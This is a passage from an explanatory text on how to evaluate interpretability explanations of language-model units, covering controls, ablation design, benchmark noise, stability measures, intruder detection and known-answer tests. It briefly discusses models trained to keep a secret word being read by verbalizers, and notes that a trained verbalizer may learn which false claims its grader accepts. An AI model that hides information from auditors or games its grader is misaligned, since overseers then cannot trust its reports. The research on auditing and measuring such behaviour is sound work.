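Removing the target's knowledge did not lower the score at all. This comparison matters, but the absolute scores mean little because guessing will often succeed. There are only ten possible answers, and Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and passes if any attempt contains the right one.

However, a probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so the facts may be barely present in the activations that Li and colleagues used. In that case, even a perfect verbalizer would have performed poorly. The study also covers only two methods and models of about 8 billion parameters, and most of its tests are factual questions. Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer would also separate the two sources of knowledge, but it barely worked. When Ministral was trained with LIT to read Llama's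 activations, its accuracy on the original benchmark averaged 8%.

### Which doubt each control answers

| Doubt | Control | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The test items give away the answer | The best rule that ignores the explanation | Whether the scorer needs this particular explanation |
| Any explanation would score as well | A shuffled explanation | Whether a slightly different explanation would score as well |
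| The finding does not depend on training | The same method on a randomised network | Whether another explanation fits the trained network equally well |
| The verbalizer answers from the text or its own knowledge | The text without the activation, and facts that only the target knows | Whether everything else in the description is true |

The last control carries over to audits of a model's behaviour, where the baseline is an investigator who sees only the transcripts.

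An explanation can pass all of these controls and still be false. Shuffled explanations are weak controls because they usually describe something unrelated. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'" will easily outscore "legal terms" or "days of the week". A better control would be the explanation of a closely related feature, for the same reason that EleutherAI wanted near misses among the passages where the feature is inactive.

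An explanation can also pass all three controls because one part of it is true, even if another part is false. Suppose a target model learned in training that a person named Marta comes from Peru, and a verbalizer that knows nothing about Marta describes the activation on her name as "a woman from Peru, whom the model distrusts". The text-only control fails to name the country because the text doesn't mention it. A shuffled description does worse than the original, and a random network doesn't yield a similar description. All three results are due to the word "Peru", so none of them is evidence about whether the model distrusts Marta.

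The controls mostly compare averages. Chen's 0.331 against 0.013 is strong evidence that the 49 explanations, as a group, carry information about their features. But for three of the features, the real explanation did no better than a shuffled one, and someone with a single explanation and no control for it can't tell whether it is one of those three.

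## Ablation studies of a method's design choices

A control can show that a score depends on the explanation. It doesn't show which parts of the explanation method produced the score, and anyone who builds such a method has many parts to choose. Should the explainer read 10 passages or 40? Is a larger explainer worth its price? No theory answers these questions, so researchers run *ablation studies*. They fix a measure, change one part of the method, rerun the rest as before and compare the results. (Many papers also say "ablation" for a knock-out of part of the target model.)

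Paulo and colleagues tested the design choices in their own pipeline on more than 500 SAE features. Larger explainers did better up to a point, but explanations by Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored little higher than those by Llama 70b, and both did about as well as explanations by a person. Showing the explainer more passages helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step brought no significant gain and took much more computation, so they left that out.

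### What a difference in score supports

Suppose a method scores 62 with some part and 60 without it. If the difference exceeds the noise, the part raises the score on this measure and these data, with every other part set as it was. Changing any of these conditions could change the result. When van der Ben and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, simulation and detection scores fell for the target model Apertus-8B but hardly changed for Pythia-160M. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have beaten Llama if they had tuned their prompts for Claude.

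Removing the part can't establish the stronger claim that it is necessary, because a replacement that takes less compute might do the same job. If a method uses a second neural network to find near-miss passages, the fair test is to replace that network with a keyword search instead of just removing it.

The strongest claim is that the part works for the stated reason. Showing the explainer more passages produced a small gain, perhaps because it saw more of what the feature responds to. Alternatively, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, the explanations may have become more general without becoming more accurate. Rescoring both versions with near misses, instead of random passages where the feature is inactive, could test this. A broad explanation also covers near misses, so the gain should shrink if breadth caused it. Without a comparison for which the two accounts predict different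 results, the ablation supports both equally.

### Parts that do the same job

Changing one part at a time can also give a badly wrong picture of what each part is worth. Consider an invented method with two optional parts, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 60 |
| With A | 60 | 62 |

Removing either A or B alone from the full method might lower its score by 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 12. An ablation study that reports only the single removals would then make each part look nearly useless.

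The parts overlap, so either can cover for the other. The size of the overlap is the *interaction*, the difference between what A adds when B is present and what A adds when B is absent:

$$(62 - 60) - (60 - 50) = -8$$

An author who starts with neither part and adds them one at a time draws a different conclusion from the same four numbers. The first part added raises the score by 10 points and the second by 2, so whichever part is added first looks five times as important.

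The reverse can happen too. If the scores were 50, 50, 50 and 62, neither part would improve the score alone, and removing either would lower it by 12 points. The two drops would add up to 24 points, twice the gain from using both parts together. This is plausible for an explainer that receives counterexamples and has a separate step for revising its answer, if each is useless without the other.

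Testing every combination shows how the parts interact, but $k$ optional parts need $2^k$ versions. Five parts make 32 versions, or 96 training runs with three random seeds each. Testing that many versions is feasible for changes to a prompt but usually not for changes to training. An alternative that needs fewer versions is to remove each part in turn from the full method and add each part in turn to the bare one. Including the full and bare methods, this takes $2k + 2$ versions, or 12 for five parts. If a part's effect differs between the two tests, it interacts with at least one other part.

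### Noise and the choice of a winner

All of this assumes that a difference of 2 points is real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores vary when nothing of interest has changed. Chanin ran SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, five times on the same finished SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs have to differ by at least

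$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both runs are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the detection score in SAEBench, $s$ was 0.004 around an average of 0.839, so a gap under 0.016 between two single runs means nothing.

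That threshold covers only the noise in evaluating one SAE, and retraining the SAE adds more. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. On several measures, a different variant ranked first with each of the three training seeds, so the winner would have depended on the seed if each variant had been trained only once. If all four variants were equally good, three seeds would produce three different winners 3 times in 8. Only 7 of the 34 measures separated the variants convincingly, and the detection score was not among them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that automated interpretability scores rarely reveal statistically significant differences between SAE designs.

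Choosing a design on the test data biases its reported score upward. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.015 too high. The same bias favors a new method when researchers try ten versions of it and run the baseline once. Scoring the chosen version on features that weren't used to choose it removes this bias, which is easy to do because an SAE has thousands of features.

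More data can't help if the measure shares a fault with the method, as when researchers use only the passages with the strongest activations both to write explanations and to score them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with artificial activations built from known features. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed these activations better by exploiting noise, without learning the true features, so researchers who judged an ablation by reconstruction would have chosen it.

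An ablation's result may also hold for only one measure. For SAEs trained on vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard interpretability measures do not correlate with one another. Wang et al. (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the interpretability of SAEs with their usefulness for steering. After they selected the features that steer best, the correlation was about zero and sometimes negative. So a change that makes features easier to describe does not necessarily make them more useful.

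### How far pipeline choices move a score

van der Ben and colleagues asked how much of a score comes from settings that most papers treat as incidental. They studied simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on roughly 250 SAE features from each of two target models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied four pipeline choices, one at a time:

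- *Corpus*: the mixed text collection on which the SAEs had trained, a general web collection, Wikipedia, or computer code.
- *Draw*: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- *Explainer*: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- *Wording*: the original explanation and three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

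$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the setting changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when a single feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features do. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

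| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when an explanation is paraphrased, as they should. (Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar figures for these two scores.) Changing the corpus or the draw reduces consistency far more. A low ICC across corpora might be legitimate, since a feature for code will rarely activate on Wikipedia, but that reason doesn't apply to a low ICC across draws.

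For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The explanation barely changed, so the differences in simulation score must have come from the passages. Researchers therefore can't check whether scores are stable just by comparing the explanations.

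For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7% in the main text, but the full table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. The conclusion is the same with either pair. The appendix shares for the four pipeline choices and the SAE design add up to about 100%, so they show how the variation from those five sources is divided and exclude real differences between features.

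These shares also depend on the settings in the study. Drawing 100 passages instead of ten would shrink the share due to the draw, and including a really bad SAE would raise the share due to design. The three designs may be about equally interpretable. On Pythia, the largest standardised difference between any two designs was 0.44, for simulation, and the same pair differed by 0.01 on fuzzing.

### Steady averages and unsteady rankings

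Average scores do look steady for detection, where the average over all the Pythia features stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. But an average over 240 features can easily stay steady while the ranking of the features changes.

To measure how much the feature rankings changed between draws, they compared the ten best features on one draw with the ten best on another. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and *lift* is that overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance. For detection on Pythia, the lift was 2.1, which still amounts to fewer than one shared feature out of ten. For simulation it was 0.8, slightly worse than chance. Fuzzing did best, with a lift of 6.2, or two to three shared features.

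Simulation averages were not stable across draws at all, and the way they moved is odd:

| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If each feature's passages were selected independently at random, an average over so many features should move by about 0.02 from draw to draw. Here it moves by 0.6, and almost identically for two unrelated models. Something about each draw must have affected all the features at once, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages. If so, part of the 59% is a common shift, which would cancel out when two SAEs are scored on the same draw. The result for rankings is unaffected, because a shift that affects all features equally can't reorder them.

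Two of the low figures also have simpler causes. Detection used ten active and ten silent passages, so the score moves in steps of 0.05. The spread between features within a draw was also about 0.05, so judging one passage differently can move a feature past many others. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so they contained little signal that could be measured reliably. Other versions of the fuzzing test may do better, since fuzzing matched human ratings well elsewhere.

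The study did not test validity, but with ten passages per feature, the four scores are mostly too unstable to compare between papers.

### Removing the explainer

Many of these settings belong to the explanation step, which Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed entirely in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They object that an explanation score depends on the number of examples, their format and the prompt, so a low score could be due to either the feature or the pipeline. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a sentence.

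The main test is *intruder detection*, in which a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature. Four passages activate it, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The four have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has the same average number of random tokens marked. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the four passages contain "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "60 mg" and "2 g of sand", a passage about walking a dog stands out, so the judge can find the intruder without a written explanation of the feature, such as "units of measurement".

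Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on a small language model and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. With only 10 to 20 trials per feature, a single human score can easily be off by 12 percentage points, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.83.

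When a language model did the intruder task, its scores correlated at 0.78 with fuzzing scores and 0.56 with detection scores. Squaring these correlations shows that intruder scores account for about 61% of the variation between features in fuzzing scores and 31% in detection scores. So, at least in fuzzing, much of what looks like explanation quality can be predicted from the feature alone. This fits the finding that Claude, Llama and a person write explanations that score about equally well, because a better explainer doesn't help when a feature has no visible pattern.

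Comparing the two kinds of score also helps diagnose poor explanations. A feature with a high intruder score and a low explanation score has a pattern that the explainer missed or could not state briefly, so another prompt may be worth trying. If both scores are low, a better prompt is unlikely to help, though the feature might still have a simple effect on the target model's output.

However, taking away the explanation also changes the task, so this is not a clean ablation. Intruder detection and fuzzing both use marked tokens, which may account for part of their correlation. The marks could also reveal the intruder, because many features are active on several adjacent tokens, whereas random marks are usually scattered. A judge might pick the passage with scattered marks without seeing any pattern in the meaning. Testing a rule that picks the intruder using only the spacing of the marks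 would show how much this matters. Intruder detection also doesn't test whether any particular sentence about a feature is true.

Paulo and Belrose also report a small ablation relevant to their stated reason for a design choice. To save money, they replaced the judge with a small embedding model, which checks whether active passages resemble each other more than they resemble silent ones. An off-the-shelf model did poorly. They suspected that it couldn't interpret the marks, so they trained it further on marked passages from another SAE-like network.

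| Correlation of embedding score with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human intruder detection | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Detection | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Agreement rose sharply with the two tests that use marks and fell slightly with the one that doesn't. One would expect this if the model had learned to read the marks, and it is better evidence for that explanation than a rise in all three would have been. Repeating the comparison with the marks deleted would test the explanation directly.

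### An ablation of a verbalizer's training recipe

Ablations are harder when every version needs its own training run. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed the recipe for NLAs, in which a verbalizer describes an activation so that a second model can rebuild it. The target model was Qwen3-8B. They trained three seeds of each version and added the changes one on top of another:

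| Version | What it adds | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One activation, from layer 24 at one token | |
| Multilayer input | Activations from layers 8 to 35 at that token | Better at reporting concepts injected at an early layer and some secret words |
| Attention pooling | A learned weighted average of layer-24 activations at earlier tokens | Better at dating old books, otherwise about the same |
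| Factuality supervision | 50 further rounds in which a judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones | More accurate claims about the text, but less sensitive to injected concepts |

The last version beat the baseline on most of the evaluations, but it did no better at guessing a blogger's age or at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

Because the design is cumulative, it has the same ordering problem as the invented example. It measures only what attention pooling adds to multilayer input, and the benefits of the two might overlap. In a side experiment, an NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, without the extra layers, also became better at dating books, which is some evidence that information from earlier positions helps by itself.

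Bazzani and Mossing strengthened the case for multilayer input by first showing that other layers had useful information to add. On six versions of Qwen that had learned to keep a secret word, the baseline revealed the word more reliably when it read an early layer than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They also warn against reading much into the improvement on injected concepts, because they injected the concepts at layer 12, which only the new version read directly.

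Three seeds give more evidence than one, but still not much. If a change had no effect, all three seeds would still show an improvement one time in eight, so with eight evaluations we should expect about one unanimous improvement by chance. The error bars come from resampling the test items and don't include variation between seeds, though the plots also show each seed separately. Bazzani and Mossing excluded a ninth evaluation, on whether descriptions reveal that the model has made something up, because its results varied too much between seeds. They rightly reported this, and that they still used the evaluation for another question.

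The test of factuality supervision lacks a control. It compares the new NLA with the same NLA 50 rounds earlier, so the two versions differ in both reward and training time. Training for 50 more rounds with the old reward would have separated these effects. The gain in accuracy was large enough that extra training alone is unlikely to explain it, but the cause of the loss of sensitivity is less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 also both supplied the factuality reward and later graded the claims. It had the source text both times, so gross errors are unlikely, but a different grader would still have been better because the NLA may have learned which false claims Claude Opus 4.8 accepts.

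An earlier attempt shows why the stated reason needs its own test. Bazzani and Mossing first applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, which made false claims rarer but the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the baseline wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised version wrote of a "likely university setting", which could hardly be wrong. This would have looked like a success in an ablation that measured only the share of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing noticed the vagueness by reading the output, and then had a judge score it as well. Supervision for just the last 50 rounds raised the vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

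Training length is also a design choice, and the training reward was a poor guide for choosing it. Over 12 runs covering four recipes, every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, scores for dating books and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer fell, while the reward for reconstruction kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information contributes little to reconstructing the activation, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that contribute more. A comparison of two recipes can come out differently at round 100 and at round 500, and choosing the round with the highest reward may give a worse tool for auditing.

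### What a report of an ablation should contain

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for explanation scores, consisting of the corpus, how many passages the authors chose and how, the number of independent draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 across repeated draws and a lift of at least 2. The second threshold is lenient, as a lift of 2 among 240 features still means fewer than one shared feature in two lists of ten. A report on an ablation needs several things besides:

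- The result of every run, with the noise from repeating the evaluation kept apart from the noise from repeating the training.
- How many versions the authors tried, on which features they chose between them, and how the chosen version scored on features that played no part in the choice.
- All four combinations for any two parts that might do the same job, or at least the effect of adding each part alone as well as removing it.
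- The training and tuning that each version received, including the baseline.
- Whether the method trained on the measure, or on the opinions of the same judge.
- The measures that stayed flat or got worse, and any that the authors dropped, with the reason.
- For each claim about why a part works, a comparison that would have come out differently if the claim were false.

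## Checking explanation scores against known answers

A *score-versus-accuracy analysis* tests whether the explanations with high scores are the true ones. Researchers build units whose true description they know, run an explanation method on them, and check whether the method is right more often when its score is high. Controls and ablation studies don't show this because they compare scores with other scores.

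Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, ran this check on SASC (Summarize and Score), a method they developed at the same time as OpenAI's neuron explanations. No theorem determined the details of SASC, including its score, and this check is their main argument for those details.

### How SASC writes and scores an explanation

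SASC explains *text modules*, meaning any function $f$ that takes a text and returns one number, such as a neuron's average activation over a passage. SASC needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

SASC first generates candidate explanations. It runs every different three-word phrase in a corpus through the module and keeps the 50 that produce the highest responses. A helper language model (GPT-3) then proposes five common themes based on a random 30 of these phrases. For a module fitted to one voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in a scan), the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the explanation was "food preparation".

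In the second step, GPT-3 writes ten new texts related to each candidate and ten unrelated ones. The explanation score is the difference in the module's average response:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the corpus. If the module's responses average 0.9 on the related texts and 0.3 on the unrelated ones, and $\sigma_f$ is 0.4, the score is 1.5. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score, so it uses the same number to select the explanation and to rate it.

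### Fifty-four modules with known answers

Singh and colleagues built 54 synthetic modules, each from a dataset with a short description such as "sports" or "sarcasm". An embedding model $E$ turns texts into vectors, and the module returns the negative distance between the input and its keyphrase $k$:

$$f(x) = -\lVert E(x) - E(k) \rVert$$

The "sports" module therefore responds most to text about sport. Four keyphrases occur twice with different datasets, so there are 50 distinct functions.

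To decide whether an explanation matched the keyphrase, they searched it for accepted words, and a person then corrected the errors. Because the modules for grammatical and ungrammatical text share one list of accepted words, an explanation that stated the opposite of the truth could pass the search. "Language" for ungrammatical text and "negative language and criticism" for derogatory text both counted as wrong because they contain none of the accepted words. They also checked the scores by using another embedding model to compare each explanation with all 54 keyphrases. The right keyphrase ranked first 81.5% of the time, against 88.3% by manual inspection.

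They ran three settings with three random seeds each. The last column shows an ablation that summarises the phrases the same way but doesn't use scores to choose between candidates.

| Setting | SASC | Without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Default: phrases from the module's own dataset | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Restricted corpus: phrases from another of the datasets, chosen at random | 66.7% | 54.0% |
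| Noisy module: random noise of $3\sigma_f$ on the responses to phrases | 67.9% | 45.6% |

Choosing by score adds 13 points in the first two settings and 22 in the third. The third setting favours the scoring step because the noise affected only the responses used for summarising.

Other ablations used the default setting. Two-word phrases gave 81.5%. Replacing GPT-3 with the smaller Llama 2 gave 87.0% when Llama wrote the summaries and 85.2% when it wrote the test texts. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, these results are hard to tell apart from the original. Two older approaches did far worse. A method that uses gradients to construct text that produces a strong response scored 9.3%, and a topic model scored 11.1%. Enlarging the corpus stopped helping at around 100,000 phrases. Most of these results are evidence that the settings hardly matter, which is a reasonable defence of choosing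 them arbitrarily. The ablations don't cover the number of candidates, the number of test texts, or the decision to sample 30 phrases from the top 50. The stated reason for that sampling is to avoid relying too heavily on the strongest phrases.

Singh and colleagues defend the score with a curve of cumulative accuracy against explanation score, which rises in all three settings. They conclude that higher scores indicate more reliable explanations, and that GPT-3 writes useful test texts. But the curve is based on few errors, because each setting has 162 explanations (54 modules and three seeds) and an accuracy of 88.3% means only about 19 are wrong, some of them probably for the same module. Cumulative accuracy also pools explanations over a range of scores, so those above 1 could be 90% correct as a group even if those between 1 and 1.2 were correct only half the time.

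### Real units may have no short description

Each synthetic module is built to have a short true description, and it responds more strongly as text gets closer to that description, as the score assumes. A real unit, however, may respond to several unrelated things, or to a word's position in the sentence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC covers only a module's strongest responses and assumes that a concise description exists.

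They also applied SASC to units of the language model BERT, which resemble SAE features. With no known answers, they compared its explanations with 31 that people had written in earlier work. SASC's explanation had the higher score 61% of the time, with an average of 1.6 against 1.0. But this comparison takes for granted that the score is valid, and some of the individual results are odd:

| Human explanation | Score | SASC explanation | Score |
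|---|---|---|---|
| The verb "left", meaning leaving or exiting | 4.44 | Leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| Numerical values | −0.21 | Numbers | −0.08 |
| Nouns in a list | −0.83 | Aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history and technology | 9.83 |

In the first row, two explanations that mean nearly the same thing get very different scores. In the second, a person and GPT-3 agree, but both scores are below zero. The third may show how a wrong explanation can score well. SASC's explanation is a list of nouns, so GPT-3 may have written lists to match it, and a unit that responds to lists would respond to those even if it had nothing to do with culture. SASC's lead in the average comes entirely from that unit and one other. Without them, the human explanations average 1.1 and SASC's average 1.0.

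Singh and colleagues later relied on the curve in analyzing BERT's units, excluding explanations that scored below 1 as less likely to be correct. That cutoff excludes "leaving or being left" and keeps the explanation about culture.

### The same threshold at different base rates

Even if the score worked equally well on real units, a high score could mean something quite different there. Suppose that 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones pass some threshold, and let $\pi$ be the share of all explanations that are correct. Then

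$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 60% of the explanations are correct, 87% of those that pass are correct. That share falls to 33% if only 10% of the explanations are correct, and would rise to 97% at the 88% accuracy of SASC's default setting. So a curve measured on modules where the method usually succeeds will be too optimistic for units where it usually fails.

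If 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones pass the threshold, passing multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, whatever the odds were before. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2, a 33% probability. The multiplier might carry over to real units, but it could be lower, because wrong explanations of real units may be closer to the truth and pass more often. If 60% of wrong explanations passed, the multiplier would be 1.5, and at a base rate of 10% only 14% of the passing explanations would be correct.

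### Ranking and probability

A score *ranks* explanations well if correct ones usually score higher than wrong ones. It gives a *probability* only if someone knows what share of the explanations with a given score are correct, which good ranking doesn't tell us. For example, a cutoff of 2 might perfectly separate correct explanations from wrong ones in one set of units, while another set needs a cutoff of 5. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found a milder case, in which flaws in the test items raised scores considerably without changing the order of the features much.

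SASC's scores are hard to compare between units because they depend on how often each unit is active. For a unit that is either on (1) or off (0), and on for a fraction $p$ of the corpus, $\sigma_f = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the explanation is perfect, all the related texts activate the unit and none of the unrelated ones do, so the score is $1/\sigma_f$. That is 2 for a unit that is on half the time and about 10 for one that is on 1% of the time. For the rarer unit, an explanation also scores about 2 if only one in five of its related texts activate the unit and none of the unrelated ones do. The score is still useful for choosing between five candidate explanations for one unit, since $\sigma_f$ is the same for all of them, but a single threshold for all units would accept less accurate explanations for rarer units.

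Turning a score into a probability that an explanation is correct would require a random sample of real units of the relevant kind, with answers checked independently of the score. Most units have no such answers. Yan and colleagues do attach a probability to their sets of labels for a neuron, but they assume that the right label is on their list.

### Testing the formula behind the score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 formulas for comparing a neuron's activity with the inputs that fit an explanation. Their first example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal", and precision gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit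 the explanation by the number that do either. It gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

They turned this into two sanity checks. In the *missing labels* test, they start from the correct explanation and randomly delete half of the inputs it applies to, which makes it too specific. In the *extra labels* test, they add random inputs until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 over 90% of the time in every version of the tests.

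Only correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed. The table shows selected results on real neurons. The last column comes from a separate known-answer test.

| Formula | Falls when labels are missing | Falls with extra labels | Known-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
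| Correlation on top and random inputs, as in OpenAI's simulation | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Mean activation difference, roughly SASC's score | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |

Most of the failures happen when a unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and the explanation fits perfectly. Doubling the number of positive labels adds false positives on about 0.1% of the inputs where the unit is inactive. Balanced accuracy then falls by only 0.0005, although half of the positive labels are now wrong, while correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. The mean activation difference has the opposite weakness. It barely changes when half of the positive labels are removed, because the unit is still fully active on every input that keeps its label.

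Oikarinen and colleagues argue that scores based on generated inputs generally share this second weakness because, like Goodfire's input synthesis, they can't show what else activates the unit. SASC may therefore select an explanation that is too specific.

Plain accuracy fails both tests, yet in simulations by Yan and colleagues it needed the fewest samples to get close to its true value. A score can therefore be easy to estimate precisely and still be of little use for judging whether a label is right. On a rarely active unit, for example, the label "never active" also gets high accuracy.

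For the known-answer test, Oikarinen and colleagues mainly used neurons in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron is trained to detect a named class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and again used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. A value of 1 means that every correct pair outscored every incorrect one. Because the test pools pairs from different neurons, it also penalises scores that can't be compared across neurons. But it shares the main limitation of SASC's modules, because these neurons fit their labels unusually well and the correct concept is always among the candidates.

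### True labels against random ones

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) extends scoring with generated inputs to vision models. It uses an image generator to draw pictures from a neuron's explanation, then compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. It reports the difference in average activation and the AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does.

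*CoSy* tested its score on 50 output neurons from each of four classifiers. True labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. This is strong evidence that the score can reject an unrelated explanation, but the test contains few near misses, so it would not show whether the score ranks "cat" above "black cat". Both of *CoSy*'s formulas also fail the missing labels test.

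Kopf and colleagues then used the score to rank explanation methods on hidden layers, where the right answers are unknown. INVERT, which chooses explanations by maximising AUC, had the highest AUC on four of six models and tied for first on another. CLIP-Dissect, which optimises a different quantity, had a larger difference in average activation than INVERT on five of the six. The two formulas ranked the two methods in opposite orders on three models, often by small margins. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT's objective may favour it on AUC.

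### Why optimising a score can break it

Selection favours explanations with high scores, whether those scores come from true explanations or from flaws in the scoring. Suppose again that a wrong explanation has a 20% chance of passing a threshold. If a method generates five independent candidates for a unit and all are wrong, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. With 20 candidates it is 99%. Singh and colleagues measured SASC's curve after choosing the best of five candidates, so it already accounts for that selection. Anyone who generates 50 candidates, or trains an explainer to get high scores, needs to measure a new curve.

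Evidence of this comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, who give each explanation four scores instead of one:

- *Clarity*: whether text written from the explanation activates the unit more than ordinary text does.
- *Responsiveness*: whether natural passages that express the concept activate it more than those that don't.
- *Purity*: whether the unit's strongest activations all fall on passages that express the concept. (Unlike the purity score described earlier, this one is an average precision.)
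- *Faithfulness*: how much of the model's output steering with the unit can make express the concept.

Different patterns of scores indicate different faults in an explanation. For example, one feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, but clarity is low because sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

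Puri and colleagues applied this to neurons in a Llama model, using explanations from an explainer that other researchers had fine-tuned on descriptions with high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning. That is plausible, but simulation scores might fail to reflect purity even when the explainer hasn't been trained to raise them. Repeating the comparison on the same neurons, with explanations from an explainer without the fine-tuning, would distinguish between these possibilities.

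*FADE* is a set of scores rather than a known-answer test, and explainers can be optimised against it. Puri and colleagues used it to refine their own explainer's prompts, then reported that this explainer scored 0.57 on clarity, against 0.43 for Neuronpedia's explanations. *LINE* (2026) raises a similar concern. It describes an explainer that generates concept images in much the same way as *CoSy*, then evaluates it with *CoSy*, so a good result may partly reflect the shared procedure. In another example, verbalizers' reconstruction scores rise during training while some of their claims get less accurate.

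### Harder known answers

SASC's modules each respond to a single theme. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides over 2,000 functions with more complicated behaviour: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and a smaller group in which a language model imitates part of a neural network. A function in this last group might respond to two unrelated subjects, or return the capital of any country outside South America.

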